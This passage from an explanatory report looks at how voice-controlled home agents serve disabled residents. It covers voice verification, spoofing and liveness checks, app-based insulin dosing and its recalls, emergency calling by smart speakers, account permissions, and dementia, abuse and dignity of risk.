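| Whispering | 14.8% | 15.7% | 20.9% |

Actors performed the fear and software slowed the speech, so neither row reproduces the voice of a frightened or exhausted resident. But in all three rows, the system did worst when the voice had changed since enrolment. When people enrolled in a whisper, the system recognised their whispers nearly as well as it recognised normal speech from people who had enrolled in their normal voice.

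People should enrol with the voice they will actually use. The researchers who equipped S.T.'s home did this by training his speaker while he wore his ventilator mask. Someone whose speech weakens towards evening might need a second voiceprint, recorded when they are tired. Each extra voiceprint slightly raises the risk that the system will accept a stranger whose voice happens to match it.

Fear is harder to prepare for. A frightened resident trying to open the door during a fire would be least likely to pass the voice check, and a refusal then could do the most harm.

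Ordinary ageing may matter less. In recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of interviews with public figures, the error rate was 16.8% with no nominal gap between recordings and 17.6% to 18.0% with gaps of one to five years. The gaps are approximate because the researchers dated the recordings by when the videos came out. A disease that weakens the muscles used for speech could change a voice much more in one year than ageing does in five.

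### Copied voices

Recognising the speaker leaves no code for a visitor to overhear, but a visitor can still record the user's voice. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) tested Alexa with synthetic commands that imitated 20 enrolled users. For 90% of the profiles, Alexa returned a confidence level of 300, the highest it gave for a voice match. The researchers concluded that voice matching offered little protection against such commands.

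The researchers also used synthetic speech to enrol the 20 profiles, to avoid handling real people's biometric data. The test therefore does not show directly how often a copied voice would match a voiceprint made from a living person. Reaching level 300 would not have been enough to unlock a car either, because Amazon's rule also requires the PIN.

More recent figures are less reliable. Kamel and colleagues report an equal error rate of 24% with real voices and 31% to 53% when some of the speech was synthetic, but they warn that someone must check how the experiments were run before drawing conclusions about how vulnerable the systems are.

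Any of a dependent resident's carers could record the resident's voice on a phone, and the resident cannot change their voice the way they can change an overheard code.

### Telling a mouth from a loudspeaker

Liveness detection is meant to block copied voices by checking that the sound comes from a human mouth and not a loudspeaker. Some versions need extra equipment, such as a wearable motion sensor, or send out ultrasound or radio signals. One earlier method used two microphones but worked well only when the user held a phone close to their face in a fixed position, which would exclude many of the people who most need voice control.

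Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, use only the ring of microphones that many smart speakers already have. A mouth and a loudspeaker move the air differently, which leaves different patterns in the sound, most visibly at low frequencies. A single microphone can pick up these patterns, but the room and the speaker's position distort them. The researchers therefore measure how much the sound varies around the ring. They take the logarithm of the signal at each microphone and calculate the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In their simplified model, the size of this spread is proportional to:

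(how quickly the sound fades with distance) × (the spread of the distances from the source to the microphones)

The first factor depends on the frequencies in the sound, so it carries the evidence about whether the sound came from a mouth or a loudspeaker. The second barely changes as the person moves about. For a ring of three or more evenly spaced microphones with a radius of 5 cm, the spread in their distances from a source at least a metre away is about 3.5 cm, whatever the source's direction. With only two microphones, the spread would vary between 5 cm and almost nothing as the person walked around the device.

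The system correctly classified 99.84% of 32,780 recordings, which included speech played through 14 devices. On another team's recordings, it was right 97.78% of the time, compared with 84.37% for the best earlier method. The 97.78% figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy in an unfamiliar home. At that accuracy, if the error rate were the same for live and played speech, a resident who unlocked the door four times a day would be wrongly refused about once every 11 days.

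Makers may not be using such checks at all. In 2024 He and colleagues wrote that voice assistants did not yet employ liveness detection.

### People who speak through a communication aid

A communication aid plays synthetic or recorded speech through a loudspeaker when its user types, presses a switch or looks at letters on a screen. Liveness checks are designed to reject this kind of speech because attackers can use it to impersonate someone. A more accurate check would therefore refuse these users more reliably, and trying again would not help.

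Meng and colleagues' system treats speech from a loudspeaker as an attack, so the accuracy they report does not measure how well it would work for people with communication aids. Someone who speaks with an electrolarynx, a vibrating device held against the throat, might be a borderline case, because the device produces the vibration and the person's mouth shapes it into words. A maker would have to test the check with people who speak in these ways before making it a condition for opening a door.

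Speaker verification causes trouble for people who use speech aids even without a liveness check. Many aids come with a choice of standard voices, and two people who choose the same one have nearly the same voiceprint. The system would then be recognising a voice that anyone can obtain. Some people have a voice built from recordings they made before they lost their speech. This voice is more distinctive, but anyone who copied the voice file could reproduce it perfectly.

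A spoken code suits many people who speak through a communication aid better than voice verification does. The aid pronounces each digit clearly and consistently, so a recogniser that can follow its voice is likely to get the code right, while a person with severe dysarthria may never be understood by one. The user could store the code behind a single button, although anybody who picked up the aid could then press it. Replacing the code with voice verification, or adding a liveness check to it, might help some people with unclear speech but lock out people who could already use the code.

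Exempting communication aids from the liveness check would restore access for the people who use them, but the agent would need to recognise an aid. If it relied on sound alone, an attacker could play a recording of the aid. The aid could instead send the request to the home agent as data, using a digital key stored in the aid, without going through a loudspeaker.

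## Medical devices and emergency calls

Safeguards on door locks mostly check who is asking, because a stranger who gets in is a danger to the resident. Safeguards on an insulin pump must also check the request itself, because one misheard number can put the rightful user in hospital. For emergency calls, a refusal is more dangerous than a mistaken call, which usually wastes only a few minutes, because someone can die if a needed call doesn't go through.

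### How a phone orders an insulin dose

An insulin pump is a small device, worn on the body, that delivers insulin under the skin. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, need a slow supply all day and an extra dose, called a bolus, at meals or when their blood glucose climbs too high. In February 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a phone app that can order a bolus from Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump. Tandem called it the first cleared app to do so on both iPhones and Android phones, according to HCPLive's *Tandem Diabetes Receives FDA Clearance for t:connect mobile app*.

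Until then, users had to start each bolus on the pump itself. In *Tandem Diabetes Makes Managing T1D More Convenient* (2022), published by the American diabetes charity JDRF, one user explains that she often keeps her pump on her bra or in her tights, where it is hard to reach many times a day. A person who can use a phone on a wheelchair tray but cannot reach under their clothes has the same difficulty at every meal.

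To order a dose, the user unlocks the phone, opens the app and enters either the carbohydrate in the meal or a number of units. The app shows the dose and asks for confirmation, and the phone checks a passcode, fingerprint or face. The app then sends the request to the pump over Bluetooth. The pump will not deliver a dose above a preset maximum, which is 10 units by default on the t:slim X2. Healio's *FDA approves first smartphone app for bolus insulin delivery* (2022) reports that the user can also cancel a dose from the app.

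Cancelling a dose stops only the insulin still in the pump. Nobody can remove the insulin already under the skin, and it keeps lowering blood glucose for several hours. The remedy for an overdose is to take sugar or, in a severe case, to have someone else give glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. A person who cannot lift a glass also needs help to take the sugar.

The maximum dose limit prevents only large errors. Suppose one unit lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a home agent mishears "one point five units" as "five units". The extra 3.5 units would lower their glucose by a further 175 mg/dL. Even someone starting at the top of the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL would be in serious danger unless they ate sugar quickly. The 10-unit limit would not stop this dose. A spoken code or voice check wouldn't either, because the right person is asking. Reading the number back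 might catch the error, if the user can hear it and knows what the dose should be.

No pump maker appears to offer a cleared product that lets users enter a dose by voice, and the announcements of Tandem's clearance don't mention one. Android's Voice Access might let some users control the app by speaking, but a misheard number would be just as dangerous.

### What has gone wrong with phone control

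The most serious recall of Tandem's app was due to repeated crashes, not a wrong command. Version 2.7 for the iPhone, released on February 12, 2024, could crash repeatedly, and the phone automatically restarted it each time. This cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Without insulin, a person can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 85,863 devices in the United States and, by April 15, 2024, 224 reported injuries (about one for every 380 devices) and no deaths.

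In March, Tandem asked customers to install version 2.7.1. In August it warned that batteries might still be draining after that update, and it released another fix on August 20, six months after the faulty version came out. Meanwhile, customers were told to watch the battery level, charge the pump before bed and carry backup supplies. These steps are harder for someone who cannot see the battery display or plug in a charger.

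Phone apps have also produced wrong doses. In late 2023 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5 pump, warned that its Android app could ignore a decimal point if the user typed it first when changing a dose. Someone who entered ".5" could get 5 units, ten times the intended dose. The error resembles the misheard number above, but this user typed the dose, which people tend to assume is safer than saying it aloud.

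Deliberate attacks have so far been more a possibility than a recorded cause of injury. Medtronic recalled the remote controls for its older MiniMed insulin pumps, extending the recall to all of them in 2021, because someone nearby could record the radio signal and replay it to deliver another dose. Medtronic had no reports of anyone being hurt this way. Someone who overhears a door code could similarly reuse it.

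### What blind users and people with limited hand movement can do

Disability organisations say the screen is the main obstacle for blind users. Many glucose monitors, insulin pumps and blood pressure readers have no speech output, tactile markings or audible tones, according to the American Council of the Blind's *Tell Congress to Support the Medical Devices Nonvisual Act* (2025). The National Federation of the Blind's *Pass the Medical Device Nonvisual Accessibility Act, H.R. 5605* says blind people cannot use such devices safely without help. Both organisations are campaigning for a law, and neither gives figures for how many people go without a pump or depend on someone else to run it.

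Some pumps can be used partly without the screen. On the t:slim X2, users can order a dose by counting presses of a physical button, and the pump confirms the count with beeps or vibrations. The button does not give access to the pump's menus, and Tandem's user guide still requires users to see or hear well enough to recognise the pump's alerts. A phone app could be more accessible, because phones come with screen readers that speak the text under the user's finger. But a screen reader works only if the maker has labelled every button and number, and a mislabelled number on a dosing screen would be worse than an unlabelled one.

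Phone control helps people with limited hand movement if they can already use a phone. Somebody still has to fill the pump with insulin, place a new needle or pod under the skin every few days, and change the glucose sensor. S.T., the young man with Duchenne, could have ordered a dose once someone had put a phone in his hands, but a parent would have had to do everything else. For a user like him, voice dosing would remove one of several reasons to call for help, but would add the risk of misheard numbers.

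### The US bill on medical devices that blind people can use

The *Medical Device Nonvisual Accessibility Act of 2025*, a bill now before Congress, would make access for blind people a condition of selling many home devices. Representative Jan Schakowsky reintroduced it on September 26, 2025, with 12 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require a covered device's interface to be as effective for blind and low-vision users as for everyone else, with "comparable privacy, independence, and ease of use".

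A device would be covered if it meets four conditions:

- it is in class II or III, the FDA's two higher-risk groups, which include insulin pumps
- the FDA clears or approves it after the rule takes effect
- it has a screen or a mobile app
- it is not solely for health professionals or for use outside the home

The law would treat a covered device that fails the standard as adulterated, which means companies could not sell it. A maker could get a waiver only with clear and convincing evidence that compliance would fundamentally alter the device or impose an undue hardship.

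The bill does not say how a device must meet the standard. Its findings mention text-to-speech software but note that other methods exist, so a maker could choose speech, tones or touch. The bill would not help someone who can see the screen but cannot press it, and it leaves out every pump already on sale. The FDA would have up to two years to write the rule, which would take effect a year after publication. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the standard might not have applied until the end of 2029.

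The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Schakowsky introduced it. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Medical Device Nonvisual Accessibility Act of 2025*, still showed it there in July 2026. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Dosing systems that users built themselves

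From about 2014, volunteers wrote free software for people with diabetes who did not want to wait for approved products. The software reads a glucose sensor every five minutes, predicts the user's glucose level, and adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers. The best-known systems are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. Most users wanted better glucose control and undisturbed nights rather than an accessible screen, so these systems are only indirect evidence about disability. They still show that people will take control of a medical device if the approved version does not meet their needs, and will share the method with thousands of others.

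The early systems depended on a security flaw in certain old Medtronic pumps. The pumps accepted radio commands from equipment the company had not authorised, which let the home-made software control them. In 2019 the FDA warned that an attacker could exploit the same flaw, and Medtronic offered replacements. Users who accepted a replacement got a safer pump but could no longer use the system that ran on the old one. Households that bypass a lock's PIN face a similar choice between security and a function they use.

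The best evidence on safety comes from a randomised trial in New Zealand, which Burnside and colleagues reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). They assigned 97 children and adults to an open-source system based on AndroidAPS or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing, and followed them for 24 weeks. The open-source group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's fell from 58% to 55%. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

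Two people in the open-source group dropped out because of connection problems. The participants also had a standard set-up and support from a research team, unlike people who assemble a system at home. In 2019 the FDA reported that one user of an unauthorised system had needed medical treatment after the system gave too much insulin in response to wrong glucose readings. In January 2023 the agency cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of the user-built Loop.

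Automatic dosing also reduces the need to order doses by voice. If the software corrects most high readings itself, a user who struggles with screens has fewer commands to give, and a missed meal dose does less harm.

### Beds, wheelchairs and ventilators

Environmental control units have long been able to operate powered beds, and some adjustable beds sold to consumers accept commands through Alexa. A bed's handset usually moves the bed only while someone holds the button down, but a spoken command starts a movement that continues until it is finished or the agent hears "stop". Someone with a trapped arm, or with a ventilator tube caught on the rail, may not be able to say the word clearly. Limiting each command to a small fixed movement, such as a few degrees, reduces this risk but requires the person to give more commands.

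The problem is worse for powered wheelchairs because of their speed. People who cannot use a joystick steer with their chin, head or breath, which all give continuous control. Researchers have built voice-controlled chairs, but at walking pace a chair travels well over a metre in the second or so that a speech recogniser takes to process "stop".

Makers of home ventilators reserve the treatment settings for clinicians, often behind a locked menu, and the machines have their own alarms. A home agent could usefully repeat an alarm in another room, but letting users change the air pressure by voice would be very risky and add very little convenience.

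### When refusing is the greater danger

The cost of an error depends on the action more than on the device. Starting and stopping the same machine can call for opposite treatment:

| Action | If the agent acts wrongly | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver an insulin dose | Dangerous low within hours; no way to take it back | Glucose rises; usually time to try another method |
| Cancel a dose in progress | Glucose rises; the user can order the dose again | The full unwanted dose goes in |
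| Suspend all insulin | Ketoacidosis if nobody notices for hours | A falling glucose level may fall further |
| Raise or lower a bed | Possible trapping or a fall | Discomfort; pressure sores if it continues |
| Stop a bed or wheelchair | A short delay | Injury within seconds |
| Call for emergency help | Wasted time, perhaps a fine | Possible death |

It would make no sense to require a code before "stop" or a long confirmation before a call for help. Suspending insulin is harder to judge, because it is the safe choice for an hour but dangerous overnight, as the Tandem recall shows. A pump that accepted a voice command to suspend insulin would need to restart by itself or alert someone else.

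### Which home assistants can call emergency services

Home agents handle emergency calls less consistently than the table would suggest they should.

| Product | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | No 911 calls by default; a paid service reaches an agent who can send help | Calls and texts one chosen contact |
| Google speakers and displays | No | No |
| Apple HomePod | Yes, through an iPhone | Apple's instructions do not mention 999 |

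Emergency Assist is a paid service for Alexa users in the United States. According to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, a subscriber who says "Alexa, call for help" reaches a trained agent, who can ask police, fire or ambulance services to go to the address on file. The household needs a valid address in one of the 50 states, a verified phone number, and a supported Echo with calling turned on. The service stops if the power or internet fails, though the phone app still works over a mobile connection.

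Nobody sends help automatically; the caller has to describe the emergency. If the call drops, the agent may ring back. If nobody answers, the agent calls up to three emergency contacts to ask permission to send help. A person who collapses after the first sentence therefore depends on one of those contacts answering.

Some features of Alexa Emergency Assist suit disabled users well. If the urgent response agent cannot understand the caller, the stored address may be used to request emergency help. Subscribers can also store medical conditions and instructions for getting into the home, so a resident who cannot reach the door does not have to explain where the key is. Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist* explains that people who cannot speak can start a call by text in the app, but this requires a phone. In every household that relies on the service, the resident should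 try the test command, "Alexa, test the emergency helpline", especially if they have dysarthria.

Amazon explains why Alexa cannot dial 911, then suggests linking a mobile number from AT&T, Verizon or T-Mobile. It says this lets users call their contacts but does not say it enables 911 calls, so users cannot safely assume that it does.

None of the three calling methods on Google's speakers and displays supports emergency calls, according to a Google page that also covers Gemini for Home. A subscriber's speaker can listen for a smoke alarm and alert the user's phone, and the user can then call 911 from the Google Home app, according to Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays*. A speaker beside a bedridden resident may therefore detect a smoke alarm but be unable to call 911.

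In 2022 a relative of two people in their nineties wrote on Google's forum that the parents refused to wear an alarm, and asked whether the father could call 911 by voice if he fell and could not reach the phone (leenie626, 2022). A staff member replied that Google had put emergency calling in the app because people were more likely to have a phone with them when away from home. Calling through the app suits someone checking on an empty house, but it doesn't help someone who has fallen and can't reach the phone. The relative chose Alexa Together, which Amazon has since closed.

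Apple's HomePod responds to "Call 911" and "Call emergency services" by placing the call through its linked iPhone, according to Apple's *Use HomePod for phone calls*. If that iPhone is unavailable, HomePod tries any nearby iPhone that detected the same request, and the user then has to speak and listen through that phone. A phone across the room may be too far away to pick up a quiet voice.

British users have fewer options. Saying "call for help" makes Alexa ring and text one contact, but Amazon's *What Is an Alexa Emergency Contact?* warns that this does not replace 999. Alexa declines requests to call 999 and suggests using a phone, according to *Can Alexa help in a medical emergency*, a guide from Saga, a British company for the over-50s. Vodafone's *How to call using an Alexa device* has advertised emergency calls from an Echo for customers with an additional plan, but it is unclear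 whether new customers can still get the service in 2026. A household would need written confirmation from the phone company before relying on it.

### Why a speaker that can make calls may not call 911

An emergency operator needs the caller's location to choose the right control room, and a number to call back if the line drops. In Britain, the location is normally available automatically when a BT agent answers, according to the government's *999 and 112*. A smart speaker often has no phone number and no way to find its position. In an article for Bloomberg BNA, the telecoms lawyer Laura Phillips gave these as reasons why American regulators were unlikely to soon require smart speakers to support emergency calls. She added that more than 6,000 emergency call centres might need new equipment.

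Soon afterwards, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2019), the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended 911 duties to internet services that can call ordinary phone numbers but cannot receive calls from them. Such a service must send a precise location if it can. Otherwise it may use the customer's registered address or an approximate position, and as a last resort it may connect the caller to a national centre that asks where they are. The FCC argued that people in a crisis expect anything that works like a phone to reach 911.

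That reasoning seems to apply to a smart speaker, and a speaker that stays at a registered address is an easier case than a laptop that moves around. Google's calling service can reach most American and Canadian numbers saved in the user's contacts, but it excludes emergency calls. The FCC used Skype as its example, and it is unclear how the FCC's definition applies to a service limited to saved contacts.

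The rules may also discourage makers from offering emergency calls. In *Further letter to communication providers* (Lusty, 2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reminded providers of voice services that they must take "all necessary measures" to keep emergency calls working. Ofcom expects continuous monitoring and test calls that reach the 999 centre, because some faults affect only emergency calls and general alarms miss them. A speaker maker can avoid much of this work by leaving the call to a phone, as Apple does, or by connecting users only to each other.

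### A speaker or a pendant

A personal alarm pendant is a button on a cord or wristband that connects the wearer to a monitoring centre, usually through a base unit with its own loudspeaker. It works even for a person whose speech nobody can understand, because the centre can identify the caller without hearing them speak. Good base units have a battery and a mobile connection, so they keep working in a power cut, when an Echo would not. In Britain, older units that plug into a landline need checking because phone companies are moving landlines onto the internet.

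The pendant's weakness is that the person must wear it and be able to press it. The parents on Google's forum would not wear one, and S.T. could not reliably have pressed the button. Some models detect falls automatically, though they can miss a slow slide from a chair. A speaker does not have to be worn or touched, but the resident must be conscious, within earshot of it and able to speak clearly enough to be understood.

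Someone who can use both a pendant alarm and a voice-operated home agent should have both, because they fail for different reasons. For someone who can neither speak clearly nor press an ordinary pendant, an occupational therapist can often fit an alarm switch to whatever movement remains, such as a turn of the head. That switch should connect directly to the monitoring centre, not through the home agent.

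## Carers, relatives and who may change the limits

Most of what a home agent does depends on an account, unlike an alarm switch, which works for anyone who presses it. The account may belong to someone other than the resident, and in many homes it belongs to the relative who set everything up. The account holder can turn on voice unlocking, check when the front door opened and remove other users from the household.

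### What each account allows

Google divides the people in a home into Admins and Members. An Admin can delete the home and can add or remove people, including the person who invited that Admin. A Member can operate devices and watch live camera video. An Admin decides whether each Member can also see past activity or change settings. Before Google created the Member role, anyone invited to a home could remove devices or delete the home, according to PhoneArena.

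Apple's *Share control of your home* describes an owner, Residents and Guests. The owner can let a Resident add and remove accessories and other people.

| | Google Home | Apple Home |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove people and locks | Admins | The owner, and Residents with permission |
| See when a door was locked or unlocked | Admins, and Members with Activity access | The owner and all Residents |
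| Watch live cameras | Admins and Members | The owner and Residents |
| Access for a visiting carer | A keypad passcode, on a schedule if wanted | Guest role: chosen doors, on a schedule, only while at the home |

Google can store this history for up to 60 days and Apple for 30. According to Apple's *View smart home accessory activity in the Home app*, the owner or a Resident with permission to edit accessories can turn the log off, which permanently deletes everything already in it.

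With Alexa, what people can change depends more on whether they have the account password than on their role. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that the account owner can invite other adults, who can then manage the smart home devices without knowing the owner's login. A daughter invited this way can manage her mother's lights, but she may not know the account password, which Schlage says is needed to restore voice unlocking after a lockout. The account holder can also review and delete recordings of what people have said to the speaker, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

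Makers of locks and cameras add their own rules. With Netatmo's lock, only the household member who installed it gets control, and everyone else has to ask that person. In February, Ring's *User Permissions* (2026) announced a choice of roles for users of its cameras and alarms. Five of the six kinds of user in Ring's comparison can watch live video and see past events, but only the owner can delete recordings.

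### When someone else holds the account

*AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "passive users" for people who live with smart devices but can't control how the devices work or access the data. A disabled resident can end up close to that position in their own home. They can ask the agent to turn on the lights, but someone else decides what it will do for them and can see what they asked.

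Amazon's advice to families may encourage this. Speakers running Alexa+, the newer version of its agent, cannot switch between accounts, so Amazon suggests registering all of a family's devices under one. To save work, it recommends the account that already has the most devices and routines, which will often belong to the relative who likes gadgets. If one person depends on the system, the family would do better to choose that person's account, even if setup takes longer.

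Relatives can cause problems without any ill will. Suppose a son sets up the lock, thermostat and cameras in his mother's house under his own Google account. If he later leaves the home in the app, everyone else loses access to those devices. The speakers stay, so his mother could still ask for the weather, but she could no longer control the lock, thermostat or cameras.

If a paid agency carer becomes an Admin because nobody else was there on installation day, a resident who is only a Member cannot remove them. Making the resident an Admin too protects them only partly, because either Admin can remove the other. On Apple's system, someone removed from the home may still control a device through its maker's own app. When a carer leaves, the family therefore also has to check the lock maker's app and the keypad codes, and change any spoken code the carer has overheard.

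Putting the account in the resident's name only partly solves this problem, because a resident who cannot use a touchscreen needs someone else to change every setting, and that person will probably learn the password. A sensible arrangement would make the resident and one trusted relative Admins, give paid carers only scheduled access to the door, and let someone not involved in the daily care recover the account.

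Alexa Together, Amazon's former service for carers, let relatives manage some of an older person's settings remotely, but the feature was off until the older person chose to enable it. Managing settings this way is different from having a carer remotely approve each unlocking.

### A person with dementia who goes out at night

The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, estimates that six in ten people with dementia will wander at least once. Many come back or are found quickly, but the danger rises the longer they are missing. In a 1995 study of searches in Virginia, Koester and Stooksbury found that 46% of people with dementia who were still missing after 24 hours died. Search teams mostly handle the hardest cases, so this figure is a poor guide to the risk of an average night-time walk, but it shows why a relative needs to know soon after the person has left.

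An alarm can provide that warning without keeping anyone in. Rowe and colleagues (2009) tested a system that alerted carers at night when a person with dementia got out of bed or opened an outside door. The year-long trial included 53 Americans with dementia, about half of whom had the system. Those with the system were 85% less likely to be injured at night or leave home unattended, but the trial recorded only nine such events, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

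Consumer products can now report household activity to carers and relatives. *Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System* describes a British trial, begun in 2020, in which a telecoms company gave informal carers an app that reported activity from an Alexa device and motion-detecting smart plugs. Google lets a household choose whose use of a lock triggers a notification. A notification tied to someone's passcode may miss that person opening the door by hand from the inside, so the family should test it by opening the door that way.

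Some families lock the door instead, which deals with wandering but creates a risk in a fire. Fire services in England attend roughly 25,000 home fires a year, or about one for every thousand households, and people aged 80 and over have the highest death rate. A person with dementia may have only two or three minutes to find a key or remember a code and get out, all while an alarm is sounding. A daughter could unlock the door from her phone, but only if she woke up and the internet connection still worked. The Alzheimer's Association tells families never to lock a person with dementia in alone.

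Most smart locks have a knob on the inside, so a resident can still leave after the door is locked through an app, unless they cannot turn the knob or the door needs a key on both sides. For example, a woman with early dementia and very weak hands might open her door by asking Alexa and saying a PIN. If she forgets the PIN, she cannot leave. The PIN is meant to keep burglars out, but it now confines her, although nobody has decided that she should stay in.

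In England that decision has a legal test, set by the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Being the administrator of an account gives a relative no authority to restrict anyone. The Act leads a family through these questions:

1. Can the person make this particular decision? The Act presumes that an adult can. It treats someone as unable only if an impairment of the mind or brain stops them from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice, and only after others have taken all practicable steps to help. An unwise choice is not enough.
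2. If they can decide, they may go out. Locking them in against their will could amount to false imprisonment.
3. If they cannot, is the restriction in their best interests, and could something less restrictive achieve the same purpose?
4. Does the carer reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and is it proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is? Restraint includes restricting someone's movement even if they do not resist.

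These conditions protect a carer who restrains someone briefly, but they do not authorise a deprivation of liberty. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person under continuous supervision and control who is not free to leave is deprived of liberty, even if they seem content. A public body responsible for such an arrangement in someone's own home needs authorisation from the Court of Protection. In October 2025, the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the 2014 approach, so families and care providers should get current advice.

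A smart home makes the most difference to the fourth question, because an effective alarm weakens the case for a lock. A daughter who sleeps in the next room and wakes when the door opens would struggle to show that locking it was necessary. The case for locking the door is stronger if a man has twice walked on to a fast road before his wife could reach him, provided that she is at home and can open the door in a fire. If she goes out and leaves him locked in, the lock is much harder to justify.

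The test also depends on the time and the decision. A person may be able to decide in the afternoon whether to visit a neighbour but be unable at three in the morning to weigh the danger of walking out in the cold. An automation that locks the door at a fixed hour every night does so whether or not the person can make that decision at the time, so somebody has to review it.

### An abuser who controls the locks

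The powers that let a daughter protect her father also let her decide whom he sees. *Support or surveillance?*, a guide from Compass, an Australian website on elder abuse, warns that relatives can use smart locks to stop an older person leaving or to control who visits. Such control may begin as care, with a relative saying they only want the person to be safe, and then extend to the person's money and phone calls.

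The most detailed evidence concerns partners. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three victims of domestic abuse and 17 people who support victims in the United States. The interviewees described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices. One abuser locked the victim out of their own home by changing the code on a lock the couple had shared. In five interviews, participants described abusers who followed a victim's movements through the records of alarms, garage doors or lights. In seven, they described abusers who disturbed the home, for example by flickering the lights or changing the temperature.

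The researchers looked for people who had encountered this kind of abuse, so the interviews show how it works but not how common it is. Most participants were white women in the Midwest. A victim's dependence on the devices to get around the house is not central to any of the cases that Stephenson and colleagues describe, but such dependence would make several of the problems worse.

It can be hard to prove who changed a device's settings. A victim may be sure that a former partner is changing the thermostat, but many devices do not show who gave the command. Where a log exists, someone who shares the device may be able to delete it. A resident who cannot use the app is even less able to check, and may mistake the change for a fault.

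Victims often unplugged, reset or destroyed the device the abuser was using. For a resident with little movement, unplugging the speaker would mean losing the lights, the television and perhaps the only way to call someone. Stephenson and colleagues found that stopping the abuse was nearly impossible for victims who still lived with the abuser, and a disabled person may need the abuser's help to get out of bed.

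Domestic abuse is also more common among disabled people. The Office for National Statistics estimated that 14.1% of disabled people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales experienced it in the year to March 2019, compared with 5.4% of non-disabled people in the same age group. The figures cover all domestic abuse, whether or not it involved technology, and exclude people over 59.

Aberystwyth University's *New guide to tackle tech abuse of older people* (2025) reports that Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales recorded more than 950 domestic abuse-related crimes with older victims between May 2024 and April 2025. More than a tenth involved technology such as phones, social media and online banking. It also cites PEGS, an organisation that supports parents abused by their children, which found that 14% of the older parents it helped had experienced digital abuse from children or grandchildren. These parents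 had already sought help, so the share among all older parents is surely lower.

Neither figure separates locks from phones and bank accounts. In one case in the guide, the adult son of Keith, a terminally ill man of 67, used his father's phone and shopping accounts to spend more than £20,000. Rebecca Zerk, who co-leads the university's project on older victims, points out that many older people rely on relatives to manage their accounts and that this raises the risk of exploitation by those closest to them.

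There is still little research on locks. *Digital Dangers* (Bayne, Mumford and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,011 Americans aged 50 and over, but asked about online abuse in general, including threats, identity theft and fraud. *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, an Australian study, tested 13 consumer devices in 2020 for ways a partner could misuse them. The devices included cameras, doorbells and an air conditioner, but no lock.

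An outsider may find it hard to tell protection from abuse, because both can involve a locked door, a camera in the hall and a relative who answers for the resident. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative has been a crime since 2015, but the accused has a defence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable. The defence does not apply if the behaviour made the victim fear violence. A relative who has recorded why they restricted the door, what else they tried and when they will review the restriction can show that the behaviour was reasonable. A social worker can learn a lot by asking to speak to the resident alone, with any smart speaker's microphone switched off.

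### Dignity of risk and the duty of care

Even a well-meant restriction may be wrong. Robert Perske, an American chaplain who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, made this argument in a 1972 essay that popularised the phrase "dignity of risk". He had visited services in Denmark and Sweden, where staff let disabled people travel, work with machinery and form relationships in ways that American institutions would have prevented.

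Perske argued that people develop by facing the risks of everyday life. An institution that removes every risk also removes the chance to grow, and it injures people's dignity by treating them as unable to be trusted with their own lives, even when the staff mean to be kind. He concluded that disabled people should have their fair share of risk, in proportion to their abilities, but he did not argue that carers should stand back whatever the danger.

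Later writers have extended the idea to older people, although the argument that people learn from taking risks fits them less well. A young man who learns to take the bus may get lost twice and then manage alone for decades, but a woman with advancing dementia will probably not get better at finding her way home. The case for letting her go out has to rest on what going out means to her now, such as keeping up a habit of fifty years or seeing a friend across the road.

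The resident does not always bear the risk alone. A man who lets his home agent open the door without a code accepts a higher chance of burglary for himself, his wife and the carer who sleeps in the spare room. Because they share the risk, their objections deserve more weight than the worries of a nephew who lives elsewhere.

The duty of care conflicts with dignity of risk. It requires a care agency to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If a client walks out at night and dies, a coroner will ask what the agency knew and why the door was unlocked, but nobody holds an inquest when a client spends years indoors for no good reason. Agencies therefore have a strong incentive to restrict people. Makers of home agents have a similar incentive, because the press would report a burglary that followed a voice command but not a resident stuck in the hall.

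However, the duty is to take reasonable care, not to remove all risk. English judges have said so in cases about adults who cannot decide for themselves. In a 2007 judgment on a woman's right to keep seeing her partner, Mr Justice Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?"

In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision, and someone they trust helps them understand the options, think them through and tell others what they want. This is meant to avoid both leaving people alone with a risk and deciding for them. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to provide such support. If a resident is choosing how to unlock a door, a supporter could let them try a spoken code, a keypad and a bedside switch, explain in plain words who could get in with each, and ask a month later whether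 the choice still suits them.

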